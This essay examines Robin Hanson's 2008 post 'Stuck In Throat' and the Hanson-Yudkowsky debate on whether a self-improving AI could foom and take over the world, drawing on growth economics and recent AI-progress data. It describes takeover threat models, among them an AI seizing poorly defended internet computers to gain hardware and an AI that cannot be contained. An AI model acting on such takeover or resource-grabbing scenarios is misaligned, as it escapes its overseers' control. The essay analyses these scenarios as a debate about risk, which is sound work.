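# Robin Hanson's "Stuck In Throat": objections to Yudkowsky's story of a sudden AI takeover

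## What does "Stuck In Throat" say, and where did it come in the debate?

*Stuck In Throat* is a short blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published on 30 November 2008, in the middle of a long public argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the future of artificial intelligence. In four paragraphs Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's view as he understood it, which was that a single AI could improve itself from below human level to a point where it could take over the world, probably in under a week. He then listed what he found hard to believe. Both men used the word "foom" for a very fast rise in an AI's ability that comes from its improvements to itself.

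Hanson taught at George Mason University and, according to Reason, had worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cato Unbound listed his subjects as Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are known and well chosen, and remain so as it changes itself. He had described how one might design one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Recursive self-improvement means that an AI rewrites its own methods of thinking, which makes it better at the next rewrite.

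Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about correcting errors in one's own thinking. It began in November 2006 with a few dozen authors, but the two of them wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky moved to a sister blog, Less Wrong, early in 2009, so the debate took place during their last months together on Overcoming Bias.

Like Yudkowsky, Hanson expected machines to match human minds eventually. They disagreed about how suddenly this would happen, and in how many places. A "hard takeoff" is a rise from roughly human ability to far above it in hours or weeks, rather than years or decades. In a "local" takeoff, a single AI or project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected a takeoff that was both hard and local, which would give the leading project a decisive advantage, a lead large enough that it could take control of the world if it chose.

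Hanson also expected drastic change. In June 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggested that the world economy, which was doubling about every fifteen years, might come to double in somewhere between a week and a month. He thought the most likely cause was the emulation, or "em", a working copy of a particular human brain run on a computer. Cheap copies of skilled workers would speed up the whole economy, and no machine would have to become much smarter than a person. He mentioned in passing that a few people imagined a single machine making a whole series of innovations by itself, unnoticed, within a week, and then taking over the world. The same one-week timescale figures heavily in the argument five months later.

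### The debate in November and December 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprinted the posts as a book, with the two authors' comments under each and guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The main exchange opens with Hanson's *Fund UberTool?* on 12 November and is nearly over by 11 December, when Yudkowsky published a bare list of his positions under the title *What I Think, If Not Why*. These are the posts that bear most directly on Hanson's summary:

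| Date (2008) | Post | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November | *AI Go Foom* | Hanson | A first attempt to summarise Yudkowsky |
| 12 November | *Fund UberTool?* | Hanson | An imaginary firm whose tools improve one another until it can take over the world |
| 29 November | *Total Tech Wars* | Hanson | The danger of expecting the winner to take all |
| 30 November | *Singletons Rule OK* | Yudkowsky | Whether a world with one decision-maker at the top must be a bad one |
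| 30 November | *Stuck In Throat* | Hanson | The second summary, with objections |
| 1 December | *Recursive Self-Improvement* | Yudkowsky | Why an AI that rewrites itself should either stall or explode |
| 2 December | *Hard Takeoff* | Yudkowsky | Further reasons to expect a sudden jump |
| 3 December | *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* | Yudkowsky | Which paths his analysis allows |
| 10 December | *What Core Argument?* | Hanson | A third summary, less patient |
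| 11 December | *What I Think, If Not Why* | Yudkowsky | His positions, without the arguments |

The book is not strictly chronological. *AI Go Foom* is tenth, after *Fund UberTool?*, although its printed date is two days earlier, and a post from February 2010 comes between *Stuck In Throat* and *Recursive Self-Improvement*. The debate continued after December. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and further posts in 2014 and 2017.

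In his other post of 30 November, *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", meaning what he would do if one project really could pull that far ahead. Hanson first answered that he would fight in a total war. In a later comment under the same post, he added that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition, and that he had tried to make this clear in *Stuck In Throat* too.

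### The post in order

"Stuck In Throat" is Hanson's second summary of Yudkowsky's argument, and it begins with the words "Let me try again". It lists claims, whereas his first summary, *AI Go Foom*, set out a short proof. The proof said that a machine has an advantage in improving itself because it can rewrite its own source code, and that whatever grows faster wins in the end. A single computer could therefore go from less than human to world-dominating "in a few days". Yudkowsky did not accept this as his argument. In a comment he twice described as rushed, he replied that the curve of self-improvement should be either flat or explosive, and told Hanson he was wrong to think he knew what Yudkowsky would say next.

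Hanson reads Yudkowsky as first claiming that a human-level AI will probably come about in the next few decades because "a stupid AI" makes itself smarter. The process would be very slow at first, and the outside world might not notice it. The AI would then foom, probably going from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, so people who had noticed nothing before that week would get no useful warning.

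The cause, on this view, is architecture, meaning the basic design of a mind as distinct from what it knows and the hardware it runs on. Unlike humans, an AI can change its own architecture, so it can outpace the society around it. How long this takes depends on the design it starts with. The designs of 2008 were supposedly so bad that an AI built on one would need an eternity. Better ones would come from hard, mathematical thinking and the deep insights it produces. Hanson's example of this style is the Bayes net, a diagram that shows which variables influence which, with probabilities attached, and lets a program reason from evidence to causes.

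According to the third paragraph of the summary, nobody can contain an AI much smarter than humans. If it wants to take over the world, it will, and it will then pursue whatever ends it has. How it behaved while it was weak is poor evidence of those ends. Unless its makers have a careful proof that it wants what they think it wants, they have no idea what it wants.

It follows that if you cannot prevent everyone else from attempting such an AI, the only reasonable strategy is to try to be first with a Friendly one.

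Hanson writes that he does not disagree with this last step, but the step is conditional. The paragraph begins "In such a situation" and adds the further condition that one cannot stop the other attempts. A person can fully accept it while thinking the situation very improbable, which was roughly Hanson's position. He objects to the three paragraphs before it.

Hanson finds the speed hardest to believe. An AI whose ability doubles in an hour (his example) would be growing far out of proportion to earlier growth rates, earlier trends, and the views of most AI researchers he had talked to. He doesn't say in the post what is doubling, but ten days later, in a comment under *What Core Argument?*, he explained that he meant an AI's total capacity to do things, something like economic product.

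Most of the later argument depends on the post's next claim, that the key issues arise because this timescale is so much shorter than "team lead times and reaction times". A team's lead time is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, measured in time. Suppose one AI project is three months ahead of the next. If the climb from below human level to far above it takes ten years, three months is a fortieth of the way, and the rival is close behind throughout. If the climb takes a week, the leader finishes about twelve weeks before the rival starts. The same reasoning applies to the reaction times of governments, or anyone else who might want to step in. The post never uses the word "local", but this comparison introduces the idea. Hanson called the claim about timescales the key point on which he awaited more detailed arguments.

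Hanson infers his objection about architecture from his objection about speed. He grants that architecture can influence growth rates, but he doubts that an AI will soon grow at such a rate. He therefore "must also have trouble believing" that humans will soon find an architecture good enough to produce that growth. At this stage he offers no separate evidence that such designs are hard to find.

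The post ends with three shorter doubts, put as questions. The first is whether a single "smarts" number captures most of what very different AIs can do. The picture of an AI passing from below human level to above it assumes that such a number does, at least roughly. The second is whether an AI's creators could learn its goals by slowing its growth as it approaches human level. If they could, the claim that nobody can know those goals would be somewhat weaker. The third is whether brain emulations, running faster than the brains they copy, might find it easier to track and manage an AI foom. This last question fits Hanson's view that emulations were the most likely route to machine intelligence.

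### How accurate was the summary?

The 2013 book prints no comment by either author under the post, so Yudkowsky's answer has to come from what he published afterwards. The next day, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he defined "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and "FOOM" as an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule. Hanson's "less than a week" is at the quick end of Yudkowsky's range.

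On 11 December, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky loosened the figure, writing that his core argument did not require a foom to happen within a week and would still hold if it took two years. He measured these periods in computer time. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10<sup>15</sup> serial steps in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He considered the whole range from a week to a century narrow, and he thought that a foom, if it happened at all, would probably seem fast to a human observer.

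Hanson's main objection applies much less to a two-year version of the story, which needs nothing like one doubling an hour and so clashes much less with past growth rates. Two years would also give other people time to act. Hanson answered in a comment that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. Even if *Stuck In Throat* refutes the one-week story, Yudkowsky did not think his argument depended on the takeover happening in a week.

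Hanson's retelling was less accurate about how the rise begins. In his version the stupid AI does the early work on itself, which Yudkowsky had given to the programmers. Yudkowsky described a newly built AI as "a baby" that would stall almost at once if left to improve itself, so its makers push it along with their own knowledge until its improvements are big enough to set off others. The difference came up again on 10 December, when Hanson guessed that the AI's capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in roughly a week. Yudkowsky thought that figure was wrong for anything but the tail end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that pushing the AI to a critical point would take some years, and that its capability would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more afterward.

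Hanson also combined two cases that Yudkowsky kept separate. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky described programmers with partial insight, or none, who build a mind duller than themselves but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, works out how intelligence operates, and only then enters the really fast part of the foom. He called this the major nightmare scenario for an AI that is not Friendly. Programmers with strong insight, by contrast, might build a mind that modifies itself with provable precision, and he saw no other way to get a Friendly AI. He also allowed for an AI that its researchers push smoothly up to average human ability, which he thought less likely and would count to some degree against himself. The list of 11 December has the same division, with shallow insight as the default case and deep insight as the desired one. So when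 Hanson has Yudkowsky expecting "success" to come from deep insights, he is combining the foom Yudkowsky hoped for with the slow, self-taught beginning of a different one. However, the same list also contains the statements that intelligence is mostly about architecture and that architecture is mostly about deep insights, from which one could easily derive Hanson's paragraph.

At the end of *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's summary of his views, which he quoted as "primitive AI fooms to sophisticated AI", did not fully represent them. He called it one entry, though a major one, in a "bestiary" of possible paths. The wording he quoted is in neither *Stuck In Throat* nor *AI Go Foom*, so it is unclear which of Hanson's statements he meant. The complaint still fits *Stuck In Throat*, since Hanson gave only one path there. A day later, Yudkowsky implied that Hanson had got his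 positions mostly or entirely wrong.

That seems too harsh, at least for this post. Its paragraph on control closely matches Yudkowsky's own list. In that list, the default AI makes haphazard changes to itself that may shift its values, and those values freeze for good once it is clever enough to guarantee its own modifications. Yudkowsky also says that testing cannot show that the makers have passed on the values they intended, and that they need a guarantee that survives a billion successive self-modifications. Hanson's "carefully proven" is a fair summary of these points.

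Hanson was vaguer about what a Friendly AI would want, describing it as something "carefully chosen to be as reasonable as possible". Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers should not choose the AI's values at all, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. They should have the AI work out which values the whole human species would settle on after full reflection, and act on whatever had the most coherent support. He called this the first, last and middle thing he had to say about Friendly AI. Hanson's description is consistent with this proposal, but a reader could not work out the proposal from it.

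Hanson mentions in his summary that the AI can change its architecture while humans cannot, but he leaves out a more important point about why a takeoff would be local. Yudkowsky's list opens with the claim that a well-designed mind would need much less data and computing than a human does, so little that a small pool of programmer-teachers, and later a large store of electronic data, would be enough. An AI like that would not need the rest of the economy to grow.

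On 1 December, Yudkowsky wrote that most people object to the "fast" part of his scenario, whereas Hanson "objected to the 'local' part". Yet only the day before, in *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson had called the growth rate the hardest thing to believe. Yudkowsky's description does not literally fit the post, but it is more accurate as a reading of Hanson's position over the whole year. Hanson had forecast a world economy that doubles every week or month, so he did not object to speed as such, and in the post he links his doubts about speed to the lead one team could gain over all the others. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduced a later passage in which Hanson used the word "local" himself. He described a "local explosion", in which one AI system and a small supporting team start with tiny resources and find a big innovation in software architecture.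 In 2008 he had combined the two objections, because he found an hourly doubling time incredible given the historical record and thought it would also let a single team leave everyone else behind.

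## Could an AI pass from below human level to far above it within a week?

In *Setting the Stage*, on 18 November 2008, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%.

### Hanson's picture of past growth

Hanson's doubts came from economic history. He saw the human past as a few long periods of fairly steady growth, with sudden jumps in the growth rate when humans, farming and industry arrived. The jumps seemed to him similar in size. If the pattern continued, he expected another within the next century, which would take several years and leave the world economy growing 100 to 1,000 times faster. The economy was doubling about every fifteen years, so it would then double somewhere between every eight weeks or so and every five or six days.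 Hanson guessed a doubling time of a week to a month.

The economy of 2008 doubled about every fifteen years, or 131,000 hours, so something that doubles every hour grows five orders of magnitude faster. That is roughly two of Hanson's historic jumps in growth rate at once, and in one machine instead of the whole world.

The hourly figure is also faster than Yudkowsky's story requires. He expected a rise of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, or seven to twenty doublings. To fit these into a week, an AI would have to double every eight to twenty-five hours. That is still thousands of times faster than the economy doubles, so the objection still holds.

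A series with only three jumps is limited evidence about the next one. Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the next growth rate turned out too fast, too slow, or not exponential at all. In a comment under *The Weak Inside View*, Hanson gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had. With that much doubt, he cannot use the series alone to justify a probability of less than 1% for a sudden takeover. The rest of his confidence has to come from doubting that the growth would happen inside a single project, and in *Wrapping Up* he said this was the real sticking point.

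He also relied on the view of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades away. But that view is about when human-level AI would arrive, and gives little evidence of how fast it would improve afterwards.

### What a lead is worth

The faster AI improves, the more a given lead is worth. If two teams follow the same exponential path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lead time / doubling time).

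| Doubling time | Lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 3 months | about 1% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 8 times |
| 1 week | 3 months | about 8,000 times |
| 1 hour | 1 day | about 17 million times |

A coalition of rivals might match an eightfold advantage, but nobody could match an advantage of 17 million times, even though the team that holds it started only one day earlier.

The weekly row is awkward for Hanson because it lies inside his own forecast. A three-month lead amounts to a factor of 8 at the slow end of his range and 8,000 at the fast end. He could accept this because his doubling time was for a whole economy, in which competitors buy from and copy one another, so each firm's growth spreads to others. Hourly doubling would remove most of that protection, because even a rival able to copy everything would probably need more than a day to do it.

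### Why Yudkowsky expected the old trends to break

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was extending a curve past the point where its cause changes. He argued that throughout history, the thing doing the improving has stayed roughly constant. Natural selection worked on brains at a steady rate, and brains improved steadily or with a slight acceleration. Human brains then worked on science and technology without changing much themselves, and knowledge and output grew exponentially or a little faster. An AI that redesigns itself would be the first case where the thing doing the improving is also what gets improved.

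In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If you spend the interest every year, your total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. If you use the interest to buy more of the same bonds, your rate of earning depends on what you have already earned. The equation becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential e<sup>mt</sup>.

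Hanson could answer that the economy already reinvests, and that engineers already use computers to design better computers. Yudkowsky took up that case four days later in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He proposed testing the strength of a feedback loop by changing the accumulated product and seeing how much the rate of progress responds. He guessed that if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to work on ten-year-old computers, chips would double in power every nineteen months instead of every eighteen. If the engineers had computers from ten years in the future, he guessed, chips would double every seventeen months. The loop exists but is weak, because computing power isn't what limits the engineers.

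Then he imagined that the engineers are themselves emulations running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take nine calendar months, the next take four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings is over within three years. If y is the working time the engineers have experienced, and chip speed grows as e<sup>y</sup>, the equation is dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>. Its solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

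Physical limits would stop the real process somewhere, as Yudkowsky said. But a pause along the way would be much shorter in calendar time than in research time. He supposed that chip progress stalled for ten years of research. Engineers already running 256 times faster than at the start, after eight doublings, would get through those ten years in about two weeks.

He used this example to show how much a strong feedback loop can bend a curve. He did not offer it as a forecast, and called it not the tiniest bit realistic. Its researchers get faster but no smarter, so it leaves out the increase in intelligence that he thought most important.

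His main conclusion from this was that a chain of processes like these should either "flatline" or "FOOM" when it feeds back into itself. A program that optimises other programs, for example, flatlines when run on its own code. It gets perhaps 50% faster once and never improves again. An AI would improve gradually, on a human timescale, only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate. He called this the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI very unlikely to pass through it.

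### Other causes of a jump

*Hard Takeoff*, published on 2 December, added reasons that don't depend on the feedback loop.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more machines. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which can go from harmless to explosive when someone adds more uranium.

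Yudkowsky also gave insight as a cause. He expected a discontinuity when an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do, because it could then redesign itself as a whole instead of adjusting parts. As evidence that small changes can have large effects, he cited the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar overall anatomy, but four chimpanzees together are less capable than one human. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion of a threshold, because many separate improvements could have accumulated over five million years.

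He also cited human evolution as evidence against the idea that each step up in intelligence must require far more resources than the last. Evolution did not need a thousand times more brain or time to get from apes to people. Hanson replied that a factor of four between two brains is far from enough to show that natural selection met no diminishing returns. He was right, because the comparison involves one lineage over one stretch of abilities and is weak evidence about what lies above the human level.

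Yudkowsky complained in *True Sources of Disagreement* that a week sounds short only to people. A processor performs 10<sup>15</sup> serial steps in a week, and a neuron firing a hundred times a second would need about 300,000 years to do the same. The comparison removes one bad reason for disbelief, that nobody could think enough thoughts in a week. It shows much less about how quickly an AI could learn things it has to find out by experiment.

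### Hanson's rejoinders

Two days after *Hard Takeoff*, Hanson answered with *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. The title refers to internet start-ups' sales forecasts, which stay flat at first and then shoot upward. He imagined a firm telling investors that it had studied many models of demand. In about half of them it loses its million dollars, and in the rest it makes billions, so the firm argues that even a 0.1% chance of making billions would justify the investment. The argument fails because we have seen how rarely a million dollars turns into billions. Half of a set of equations may produce explosive growth even though such growth is very rare in the world.

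Hanson didn't think the feedback loop was new. Economies are full of them. Better transport, for example, allows larger markets, which allow more specialised firms, including firms that specialise in improving transport. Usually dozens of relevant factors change together. Several loops operate among them while other things slow growth down, and the overall result is ordinary exponential growth with an occasional jump. If you model only two factors that speed each other up, he wrote, growth in your model can easily go to infinity.

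Yudkowsky asked what argument there was for fundamentally diminishing returns. He thought human economies suffer from bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations, none of which would affect a single mind. Hanson answered that people take the easiest gains first. This applies to a single mind as much as to an economy, and it is his best short objection to the foom story. It turns the dispute into the quantitative question of whether an AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

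Hanson's complaint about method was less successful. He said that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions he had made up, whereas growth economists had spent decades testing theirs. He thought new ideas should be tested on familiar matters before anyone applied them to the distant future. Yudkowsky replied in *Underconstrained Abstractions* that past data often fit several theories equally well. For example, Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, might depend on how much time has passed or on how much thinking researchers have done. Both theories fit the past data because researchers have always thought at the same speed, but they give very different forecasts once the researchers are AIs running on the chips.

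Hanson cited his own paper on growth with machine intelligence as an example of the approach he preferred. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it never mentioned minds faster than human ones. Hanson explained that a simple growth model uses one quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. But Yudkowsky kept pointing out that ten thousand researchers working for a year cannot do what a hundred can do in a century, and a single total for labour doesn't show that difference. Hanson's model was no better tested on this point than Yudkowsky's account, because nobody had ever observed the situation either described.

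Hanson has continued to argue the case. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists several conversations about AI risk in spring 2023, including one on the Bankless podcast on 17 April titled "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong".

### How narrow is the keyhole?

Yudkowsky's claim about the keyhole can be checked with simple equations. In his story of the emulated engineers, chip speed grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the power were 1 instead of 2, growth would be exponential. But the power could be anything in between, such as 1.1.

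With dy/dt = y<sup>1.1</sup>, growth accelerates very slowly. The doubling time halves only after ten doublings, when y is about a thousand times its starting value. If the doubling time starts at a year, ten doublings take about seven years, and after a millionfold increase doubling still takes three months. In the equation, y reaches infinity after about fourteen years. However, the doubling time falls to a week only when y has grown by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, and a real system could meet a limit long before that.

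If the power is slightly below 1, growth slows in a similarly gradual way and never stops. With 0.9, the doubling time becomes twice as long after ten doublings. An AI could therefore improve itself over years, at close to a steady exponential rate, in a fairly wide range of cases, wider than Yudkowsky's keyhole metaphor suggests.

Yudkowsky also put the claim another way, which Hanson quoted, saying that the AI will not hit "the human timescale keyhole". In this version, the shape of the curve hardly matters. Steady exponential growth would count as a foom if the doubling time were one hour, and as a flatline if it were a thousand years. This version therefore can't rest on the feedback argument. It needs a reason to think the starting speed would be high, and Yudkowsky pointed to the speed of processors and possible sudden gains in hardware. He also doubted that anyone could describe a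 self-improving AI by solving equations for its growth, and kept his predictions qualitative.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put numbers on Hanson's point about easy gains. It models what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. The outcome depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in capability for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. If r is above 1, the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work, so each doubling takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, each takes longer. My equation with the power 1.1 corresponds to an r of about 1.1.

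Estimates of r vary widely. Forethought cites a central value of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4, and a central value of 0.8 for computer chess. Its best guess for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, which it cut to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run fewer experiments. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at 2 it takes about 70% as long. That range includes Hanson's fizzle, the keyhole and Yudkowsky's explosion.

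Even a high value of r does not take software from human level to far above it within a week. Suppose r is 3 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. By then about ten weeks have passed, and the software is 32 times more capable than when it first matched human researchers. Under the equation, all the remaining growth happens in about eight more days. So a week of very fast change is possible at the end, but the whole climb from human level takes months.

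Training time is a further obstacle. Developers in 2025 typically needed months of continuous computing to train their most powerful systems, whereas Yudkowsky pictured an AI that edits its own source code. Forethought answer that better methods would shorten training too. In their example, a thirtyfold gain in efficiency lets developers make the next system larger and also cut a two-month training run to about twenty days. A foom within a week would need either many such reductions beforehand or ways to improve an AI without retraining it, such as better prompts and surrounding software. Both are possible, but training time looks like a stronger reason to doubt a one-week foom than anything in the record of economic growth.

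### The pace of AI progress

Measured AI progress is fast and has sped up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons grew about threefold a year until 2024 and were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026. The post's forecast was a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

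Tenfold growth a year means a doubling about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around the release of "reasoning" models in 2024. It said progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

A doubling every 3.6 months is about 2,600 times slower than a doubling every hour. The two figures measure different things, since Hanson meant an AI's total capacity to do things and a time horizon is a length of task. Still, none of the published trends looks like a foom.

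AI was already helping with its own development by early 2025. Several AI researchers told Forethought that GitHub Copilot, a program that completes code as people type, had roughly doubled their productivity while programming. Programming is only part of AI research, so the research overall would have sped up by less. Forethought expected that as AI took over more tasks, people would spend more time on the tasks it could not yet do.

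These figures don't prove Hanson right, because Yudkowsky's forecast was about what happens after an AI can do AI research unaided. Until then, he expected human programmers to push the AI along at a human pace. Even if AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly, people doing the last tenth at their usual speed would limit the speedup to ten times, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to about eleven days. That limit would disappear once the AI also did the last tenth. Computing power and training time would then set the pace, and we can't tell from trends in the years of human involvement how tightly they would limit it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress fit into months after automation.

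In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that would prove his analysis wrong. One was an AI that its programmers push up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, while it gains no insight into its own workings and its ability keeps rising smoothly. According to Forethought, the best systems in early 2025 could beat human experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, though people did better when they had longer. If AI comes to exceed people at research in general and the doublings still take months, that will be the outcome Yudkowsky ruled out.

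## Would better architecture put one AI far ahead of all the others?

In *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson doubted that anyone would soon find an architecture good enough for such fast growth, but his only argument there was that the growth was hard to believe. He gave other reasons in separate posts, some written weeks earlier and some as late as 2013. He thought that useful systems depend on many small insights, which competitors copy from one another. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights would account for most of an AI's ability, and that the AI that had them would keep the benefit.

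### Tools that improve tools

In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were investors considering a firm called UberTool, which has a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The firm plans to keep the best tools for itself and use them to make better ones, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade them that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, tools improving one another had substantially changed the world's growth rate no more than three times in human history.

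The next day Hanson gave a real example. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, and so at designing computer tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, email and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

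Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make writers 20% more productive, the real gain might be only 2%, because most of the work of writing happens in the brain, where software can't reach it. A firm also gets most of its progress from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own research adds 0.5% to the total. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be different if UberTool were itself a mind, able to take over more and more of the thinking that the outside world does for it.

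This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also implies a demanding condition for a local takeoff. An AI project that still depends on other people's chips, research and data has the same problem Engelbart had, however clever its software is.

### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson did not deny that large insights exist. In a November 2008 comment, he guessed that insights follow something like a power law, with many that help on a narrow range of problems and a few that help on a wide range. In their live 2011 debate, Yudkowsky estimated that about ten more insights were needed and thought that only one or two of them might be important.

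Hanson's favourite example of the patient approach was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed common-sense facts into a computer by hand, in a logical language. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, which Yudkowsky admired as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI yet built. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson argued that anyone so impressed by Eurisko should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. If architecture was overrated, a foom that depended on it was less plausible.

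Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what the AI could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, while Cyc could do only some counting and simple logic. Hanson objected that if you replaced every word a person spoke or heard with a random symbol, the person couldn't hold a conversation either. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't show that Cyc understood anything.

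In his February 2010 post *Is the City-ularity Near?*, Hanson compared minds with cities. By his rough figures, real estate in the New York area was worth over 30% of all real estate in developed countries in 2002. Most of that value comes from how the city is organised, which nobody understands in any depth. Still, nobody fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect city and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work because people have got a lot of details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. However, the comparison assumes what he needed to prove, because Yudkowsky's case was that minds, unlike cities, have an underlying theory that someone could find.

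Yudkowsky's main evidence was that humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees with only slightly different brains. Hanson answered in 2011 that humans pulled ahead because they could accumulate culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it. He argued that language and free hands took humans past that threshold without a great advance in brain design. This doesn't explain why humans could learn language and chimpanzees couldn't, and the answer presumably lies in the brain. But if most of the gain came from starting to accumulate culture, a better design alone wouldn't necessarily give an AI a similar gain.

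### Would improvements stay where they were made?

A useful mutation in an early human could not spread to chimpanzees, but humans copy one another's inventions, and Hanson asked why AIs wouldn't do the same. He told Yudkowsky that this was the key point, and that he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue it.

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky answered that any single human skill is the end product of many specialised parts of the brain working together. He compared an AI with human-level skill only at biology research to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He therefore expected the important AIs to be general, each doing its own thinking.

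He also thought such AIs would find it hard to trade. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it, so their thoughts are in effect in different languages even if they run the same code. The barrier is much higher between AIs with different architectures. In 2008 nobody writing a new AI program could buy ready-made knowledge to plug into it, and he expected improvements to an AI's code to be just as hard to sell.

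From this, Yudkowsky concluded that several futures should not happen. Besides the smooth rise past human level discussed above, he ruled out an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. He also ruled out what he took to be Hanson's forecast, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and the whole economy speeds up together. Even if AIs did trade, he added, people would gain little, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. This is an important limit on Hanson's argument, because sharing may stop any one AI from dominating the others and still leave humans unprotected.

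Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms, as when early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, and then converge. As standards settle, competitors make smaller variations on a common design and can use one another's improvements. Hanson argued that researchers at AI conferences had incompatible designs because visionaries always do.

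In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson had already listed what determines the size of a winner's lead. A lead grows when past wins help a competitor win again, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when whoever arrives first can easily seize and defend resources. It shrinks when competitors need one another's products, share standards, leak information or own shares in one another. Yudkowsky accepted the list once Hanson reworded a sentence in the post's last paragraph. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work, and said he focused mostly on this and the advantage from past wins. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he didn't see why AIs would gain more from past wins than human teams with good tools.

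Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about method in 2013. Yudkowsky had complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own favourite historical comparison. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson called the arrival of humans, farming and industry a useful but weak guide. He argued that one more cause of growth was unlikely to produce a foom, because dozens had come and gone over the last few million years and growth had jumped only three times. The gains had also been spread more equally each time. He proposed that people had found better ways to share innovations, and we can look for the same mechanism in AI.

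### Does one number measure how smart an AI is?

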